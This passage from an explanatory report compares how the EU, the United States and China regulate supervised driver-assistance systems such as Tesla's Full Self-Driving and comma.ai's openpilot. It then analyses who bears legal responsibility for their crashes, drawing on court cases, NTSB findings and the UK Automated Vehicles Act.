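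It is also unclear who oversees the system outside the Netherlands. ETSC reports that, at a meeting on 1 July, RDW said it would contact the authorities of a country that had recognised the approval if a situation arose there. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes involving the system as they do aviation accidents, because a software error affects every car that runs the same version.

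### The vote in December

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which makes the decision, discussed the system in June and October without voting. Its agenda for 15 December lists the item "with possible vote", according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), so the committee could still postpone the decision.

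Two large countries, Germany and France, support EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. France followed on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). In July the French transport minister had found the safety guarantees insufficient. His staff then tested two cars that Tesla supplied, and Tesla made changes. Lautier points out in *Tesla FSD* that the minister hasn't said what Tesla changed or how his staff ran the tests.

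| Countries voting in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| Plus Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| Plus France | 14 | 62.4% |
| *Needed* | *15* | *65%* |

These are Tesla Mag's calculations. A country that allows the system at home doesn't have to vote for it, and even if all 14 do, they need support from countries with another 2.6% of the population. Of the remaining countries, only Spain, Poland and Romania are each large enough to provide that alone. Greece will probably vote for it, since its government announced a bill in May to allow the system, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. But Greece has only about 2.3% of the population, so its vote would bring the number of countries to 15 and leave the population share just short.

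TechCentral.ie, citing the Danish road authority, reports that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too. If the committee accepts it, the Commission has to adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other manufacturers could then use the same technology without an exemption.

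### Distraction warnings for everyone

The EU also requires distraction warnings in cars without a Level 2 system. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who looks down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h or more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds.

The higher-speed limit is stricter than the 2022 Mach-E's five-second limit, but like Ford's timer, it can miss a driver who keeps glancing away and back.

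### What American regulators can do

In the United States, NHTSA rates new cars through its New Car Assessment Program, which gives buyers some information about driver assistance. In late 2024 the agency decided to add tests of blind-spot warning, blind-spot intervention, lane-keeping assistance and emergency braking for pedestrians. It later postponed them by a year, to model year 2027. The tests are pass-or-fail, and manufacturers may sell cars that fail them.

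These features are worth testing, since crash-avoidance technology has the best evidence behind it. But none of the four tests covers how a car drives with speed control and lane centring working together, or how it keeps its driver attentive, so a car with a poor driver monitoring system could pass them all.

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB tried to fill some of these gaps. In letters of 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

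| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require recorders to store the system's status, alerts and faults |
| NHTSA | Require monitors that catch repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight |
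| Ford | Improve its monitors in the same way |
| Ford | Make BlueCruise require active emergency braking, and limit how far drivers can set it above the speed limit |

The last recommendation responds to the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford was speeding through a work zone. The NTSB also repeated its call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers and stop or limit them.

In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB has now closed that recommendation, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable, and none of its new recommendations covers mileage. This is unfortunate because the Standing General Order doesn't collect mileage either.

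The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days (by 13 July), but its recommendations are not binding. NHTSA can write binding rules, but so far its main tools for Level 2 systems have been defect investigations and the crash-reporting order.

The difference between the two models was easy to see in November 2026. RDW approved stricter monitoring for Dutch Teslas on the 16th, and five days later Tesla began releasing an American version whose notes listed looser monitoring as an improvement. American drivers may take their hands off the wheel at any speed. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon effectively allow texting while driving, which is illegal in 49 states. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's statements about texting, and a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring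 works.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car had been driving itself under supervision at 116 km/h. The car warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. Even on a dry road with a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds, the car would need about 155 metres to stop from 116 km/h, a distance it covers in 4.8 seconds at that speed.

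China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned carmakers in April and told them to test their driver-assistance systems thoroughly, state the systems' limits clearly and stop exaggerating in advertisements. According to press accounts of the meeting, the ministry also barred carmakers from using terms such as "autonomous driving" for these systems and from trying out unfinished software on thousands of customers.

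The ministry had begun tightening control of software updates before the crash. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator required manufacturers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them. After the crash, the ministry pressed manufacturers to release updates less often. This should discourage them from using customers as testers, but it could delay safety fixes.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for what China calls combined driver assistance, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. The draft distinguishes systems that keep to one lane, systems that also change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. It combines track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents. The car would have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, escalate its warnings and record data for investigators. The final standard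 may differ.

China's draft takes a similar approach to Regulation 171. The main difference is that the draft is for a mandatory national standard that covers navigation systems for city streets from the start, while Europe has allowed Tesla's system on city streets through an exemption.

### The three systems compared

| Question | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before sale? | An approval authority such as RDW, as well as the manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and test bodies under the ministry's approval system |
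| What must driver monitoring do? | Check hands and gaze, with exceptions for hands-off driving | No federal requirement for Level 2 | Check hands and gaze, under the 2025 draft |
| What must the manufacturer report? | Serious events and regular performance reports, monthly in Tesla's case | Certain crashes it learns of | Software updates before release |
| Who can stop sales? | The approval authority, by withdrawing its approval | NHTSA, after finding a defect | The ministry, by suspending approval; the market regulator can order recalls |

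### How much should the rules prescribe?

Manufacturers have a reasonable case against detailed rules. Regulation 171 was less than two years old when its second major revision went to a vote, and Tesla needed some exemptions only because the law was written for a different software design. Rules can also make a car drive worse. In late 2025 Tesla argued that adapting its system to some European rules would make it unsafe and unusable in many situations. Tesla has an interest in saying so, but NHTSA similarly worries that a demanding test of emergency braking may lead carmakers to build cars that brake unnecessarily.

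Approval also takes time. If a system prevents crashes, each month of testing can allow crashes that it would have prevented, as can each month that a safety fix waits for permission. The number depends on the system's safety benefit, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

Not all manufacturers oppose regulation. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, helped to develop Regulation 171 and welcomed it. A common rule can even help a careful manufacturer. Drivers find warnings annoying, so a company that monitors drivers strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the stricter company's cars crash less. Buyers notice the warnings right away but can't easily detect the difference in safety. If every company has to meet the same minimum, none of them loses customers by meeting it.

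The other argument for rules is that they can require the manufacturer to prove its system is safe enough. Tesla had to do this in Europe, whereas in the United States NHTSA has to show that the system isn't safe enough, using data that Tesla holds. NHTSA's investigation of the system in poor visibility has been running since October 2024. Recalls can fix a known defect, but they are a slow way to set a minimum standard for driver monitoring.

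On balance, the case for binding rules is strongest for driver monitoring, because people's tendency to stop watching a reliable machine has changed little since the experiments of the 1990s. Driving software changes every few months, so a rule about how it should detect lanes may soon be obsolete. The NTSB's recommendation on monitors sensibly specifies which kinds of inattention a car must detect and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer.

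## Who is responsible when a supervised car crashes?

So far, responsibility has mostly fallen on the driver. The law still treats someone who uses a Level 2 system as the driver, and American courts have convicted people who failed to supervise. But the manufacturer can also be responsible, even when the driver is at fault. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a crash whose driver had been reaching for his phone.

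### What the driver has to do

The legal starting point, *State v. Packin* (1969), predates Level 2 systems. A New Jersey motorist accused of speeding blamed his cruise control. The appeals court ruled that people who entrust a car to an automatic device are still driving it, and are still responsible for it if the device fails.

A Level 2 system does more than cruise control, but its driver still has to know the system's limits, watch the road, stay ready, and step in without waiting for an alarm. The driver also has to be sober, because supervising counts as driving, and doing it drunk is drunk driving. Koopman notes that some people nonetheless seem to buy these cars to get home after drinking, and may believe that this is safer.

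Some of these duties are easier to meet than others. Anyone can stay sober and put the phone away, but a driver can learn the system's limits only if the manufacturer states them clearly. Koopman considers a warning that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" of little use because it doesn't tell the driver what to look for. Staying ready for hours is harder still, because people are poor at supervising reliable machines.

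### Guilt, negligence and defects

One crash can raise several legal questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. In the United States they look roughly like this:

| Question | Who usually answers | What the other side must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | The driver | Serious fault, beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment |
| Negligence | The driver, the manufacturer or both | A lack of reasonable care that probably caused the harm | Compensation |
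| Product defect | The manufacturer | An unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warning that probably caused the harm | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Safety recall | The manufacturer | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | A free repair |

A driver can be guilty of manslaughter even if the car's monitoring system was defective. If a prosecutor drops a criminal case, the driver may still lose a civil suit, because the civil standard of proof is lower.

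### Two criminal cases

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving prototype operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising from the driver's seat but had been looking at her phone. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was in control.

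The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors, including its failure to guard against operator complacency. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and got three years of supervised probation.

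The driver in the Los Angeles case was an ordinary owner, Kevin Aziz Riad. In December 2019 his Tesla Model S left a freeway on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights at that time. According to Associated Press reports from the court, a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the wheel, but nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and also got probation.

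These cases confirm that prosecutors can hold a supervising driver criminally responsible. Both ended in pleas, so they don't establish how much inattention is criminal, and no jury decided whether a driver lulled by reliable automation is less to blame than one who ignores the road. The light sentences may reflect some sympathy for that argument, though judges also weigh other factors, such as a clean record.

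### A jury divides the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned the manufacturer's responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

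McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before trial. The jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to him. Tesla's share of the compensation is $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The total of $42.6 million implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla.

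Jurors don't publish their reasons, but the claims they accepted give a fair idea of them. The plaintiffs said the car lacked a restriction that kept Autopilot off roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) summarizes these claims. In it, four business groups ask the appeals court to reverse the verdict.

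Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the car by the technical knowledge that existed when it was made.

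The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Tesla passes both tests. It says the missing features were not industry custom in 2019, so buyers would not have expected them. It also says nobody would expect the car to take control back from McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding its speed control. Finally, it argues that a car that brakes for objects beside its lane may brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind.

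The last argument is a good one, and Ford and NHTSA have both worried about the same trade-off. The argument from custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise with a gaze camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. That year the NTSB also urged Tesla and other manufacturers to limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. Florida's statute refers to the state of technical knowledge, and Tesla could hardly claim that nobody knew how to build these safeguards.

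The groups also say that a manufacturer needn't warn people about obvious dangers, such as driving while looking for a phone. How obvious that danger was to McGee depends on what he believed about the car. Looking away from the road is less obviously dangerous to a driver who thinks the car will brake for whatever is ahead than to someone driving an ordinary car. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the appeals court that jurors had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety.

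### The appeal

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before losing the case. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla had objected, among other things, to jurors hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot.

The case is now before the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's own share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The existing punitive award is already below that limit if the compensation is taken as the victims' whole loss of $129 million.

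Curley (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that Tesla maintains the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

The two sides also disagree about how the verdict will affect future cars. The business groups call it an "innovation tax" that will make manufacturers drop safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Either effect is possible. A manufacturer could respond to *Benavides* by selling less automation, but adding a camera is much cheaper, and carmakers have already been doing that.

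### Who was pressing the pedal

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The street's speed limit is 30 mph. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but data recovered from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without those data, the crash might have looked like a software failure.

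Tesla had given the same explanation within days of the crash, when its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted the pedal position and a speed of 73 mph on X (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB's report came more than three weeks later. Until then the public had only Tesla's word, and Tesla had an obvious interest in the answer. The company turned out to be right about the pedal, but a driver in a less prominent case, without a federal investigation, would have trouble checking such a claim. The fuller crash recordings that the NTSB has asked for would protect innocent drivers and manufacturers.

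The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, and its report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. Notebookcheck reports that he now faces a manslaughter charge, which in Texas requires recklessness, so it matters a great deal whether he mistook the accelerator for the brake. An override doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer, since McGee was pressing the accelerator too. But the claim against Tesla looks much weaker in the Texas case. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could argue that Autopilot had encouraged McGee to look away, whereas it is hard to see how Full Self-Driving would encourage someone to floor the accelerator.

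### When the system is an add-on

Responsibility is harder to trace when the carmaker didn't supply the system. Comma.ai sells a device that owners install in more than 325 car models. It runs openpilot, open-source software that steers and controls speed, and it has a camera to monitor the driver.

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation (PE26007) into about 30,000 devices that run comma.ai's openpilot. In five crashes, cars with the device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring 11. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot may not have detected the vehicles or responded to them adequately (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

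In one of the two fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The device was running FrogPilot, a version of the software that other developers had modified, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026).

At least four parties could be answerable for such a crash:

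- The driver installed the device, or at least used it, and had the usual duty to watch. A police car with flashing lights is about as visible as a hazard gets.
- Comma.ai made the device. It can say that someone else changed the software. But it published the code for others to modify, so modified versions were foreseeable, and its own website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control.
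- FrogPilot's developers wrote the modified version. If the fault is in their changes, they are the obvious people to blame, but volunteers who give software away may have no money to pay compensation, and a court may not treat free code as a product at all.
- Toyota built a car that accepts the device's commands. Unless its own equipment also failed, it seems the least responsible, since it neither sold the device nor agreed to its use.

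NHTSA regulates equipment as well as vehicles, so it can order comma.ai to recall a defective device. It is unclear whether a recall would fix software the company didn't write. The agency first has to establish which hardware and software each of the five cars was using. According to Infobae, comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, cancelled an earlier product in 2016 after NHTSA asked about it, and released the software as open source instead. That release is one reason a recall is now complicated.

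### Names and advertising

NHTSA's file quotes comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and the claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. Lambert points out that the fine print requires the driver to stay alert.

This contrast matters in law because advertising helps determine what an ordinary consumer expects and bears on whether a driver's mistake was foreseeable. Names alone seem to have some effect on expectations. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) gave drivers only the names of five Level 2 systems and asked about using them. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name. Most respondents didn't own the cars, so the survey shows first impressions and is weaker evidence about owners who have seen the warnings.

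In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and by describing trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise. An administrative judge found against Tesla and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 it avoided the halt to sales, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

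An injured person who sues over Tesla's advertising must show that the driver believed the message and acted on it. That is much harder than what the California DMV had to show, because the DMV did not have to connect the advertising to any crash. The DMV's finding can't prove that a particular driver believed the message and acted on it, but it makes it harder for Tesla to argue that no reasonable person could have misunderstood.

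### A cyclist and two seconds

Applying the main views about responsibility to one invented case shows where they differ. A supervised car has stopped at a red light. Without warning it pulls away at 2 m/s², and two seconds later it hits a cyclist crossing four metres ahead and breaks her leg. Owners have described Teslas setting off from red lights like this. To stop in time, the driver has to start braking hard within about one and three-quarter seconds of the car moving. A quick, attentive driver might manage it, but many attentive drivers would not.

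**The driver is responsible.** Defenders of this view point out that the driver accepted the warnings, chose to switch the system on and was the only person who could have braked. The rule is also clear, and the driver already has insurance. On this view, the driver in this case pays because they ran a red light.

That result is reasonable if the driver was reading a text message. If the driver was watching and began to brake after two seconds, it means blaming someone for having ordinary reflexes. Under ordinary negligence law, that driver may not be at fault, and the cyclist could then get no compensation unless she can sue the manufacturer. Relying on consent is also a problem because neither the cyclist nor Benavides gave any. A driver's acceptance of the risks may weaken the driver's own claim against the manufacturer, but it can't waive anyone else's.

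**The manufacturer is responsible.** *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident in a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology at their own expense, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. She draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Supervised driving fits the pattern because the manufacturer designs the driver's task and can predict that people will do it badly.

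The attentive driver in the example is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The driver with the phone is a harder case. Elish describes how blame gets misplaced but not how to divide it, and if the manufacturer always paid, drivers would have one less reason to watch the road.

Koopman counts errors that an ordinary supervisor can't correct as design defects. He also has a more usable test for the case of the driver with the phone. When someone blames a crash on inattention, he would ask whether the monitor detected the inattention and whether the car then acted to reduce the risk. Here the car was standing still, so it could easily have reduced the risk by waiting for the driver to look up.

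William Widen and Koopman propose an intermediate position in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) and related papers. They would treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible for the software's negligence. The human would share responsibility only after having a fair opportunity to prevent the harm.

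This helps the cyclist because she would not need experts to find a flaw in a neural network. A careful human would not set off through a red light in front of a bicycle, so the computer driver was negligent and the manufacturer owes her compensation. If the human driver was watching the road, two seconds without a warning was hardly a fair opportunity to intervene. If the human driver was on the phone, the manufacturer could recover part of the compensation from them.

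Manufacturers can fairly object that they would be paying for the mistakes of customers who promised to supervise, and that car prices would rise. It can also be unclear who is driving, as when the software steers and the human presses the accelerator. Still, this approach seems the most convincing of the three, because it gives the company and the driver a reason to be careful. A Florida jury can reach much the same result by assigning percentages of fault, but that took more than six years for Benavides and Angulo, and few lawyers would sue Tesla over a less serious injury such as a broken leg.

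### The British line

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. While the authorised feature is on, the "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is accountable to the regulator instead. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

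A 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car that isn't authorised as self-driving in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself. The government aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

None of this protection covers a Level 2 driver. In an authorised car, the cyclist's claim would go to the insurer and the user would face no charge for the red light. In an assisted car running the same software, the driver would have the same two seconds to react but could be prosecuted. There is good reason to draw a line somewhere, because immunity would invite assisted drivers to stop watching, but this line leaves the attentive driver in the worst legal position of anyone involved.

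It also rewards a manufacturer for keeping its system classed as driver assistance. Koopman describes a similar "Level 2 loophole" in American states whose laws for automated vehicles start at Level 3. A company can avoid those laws by declaring that a person supervises the car. He warns that a company might do this even if that person is watching ten cars at once from somewhere else.
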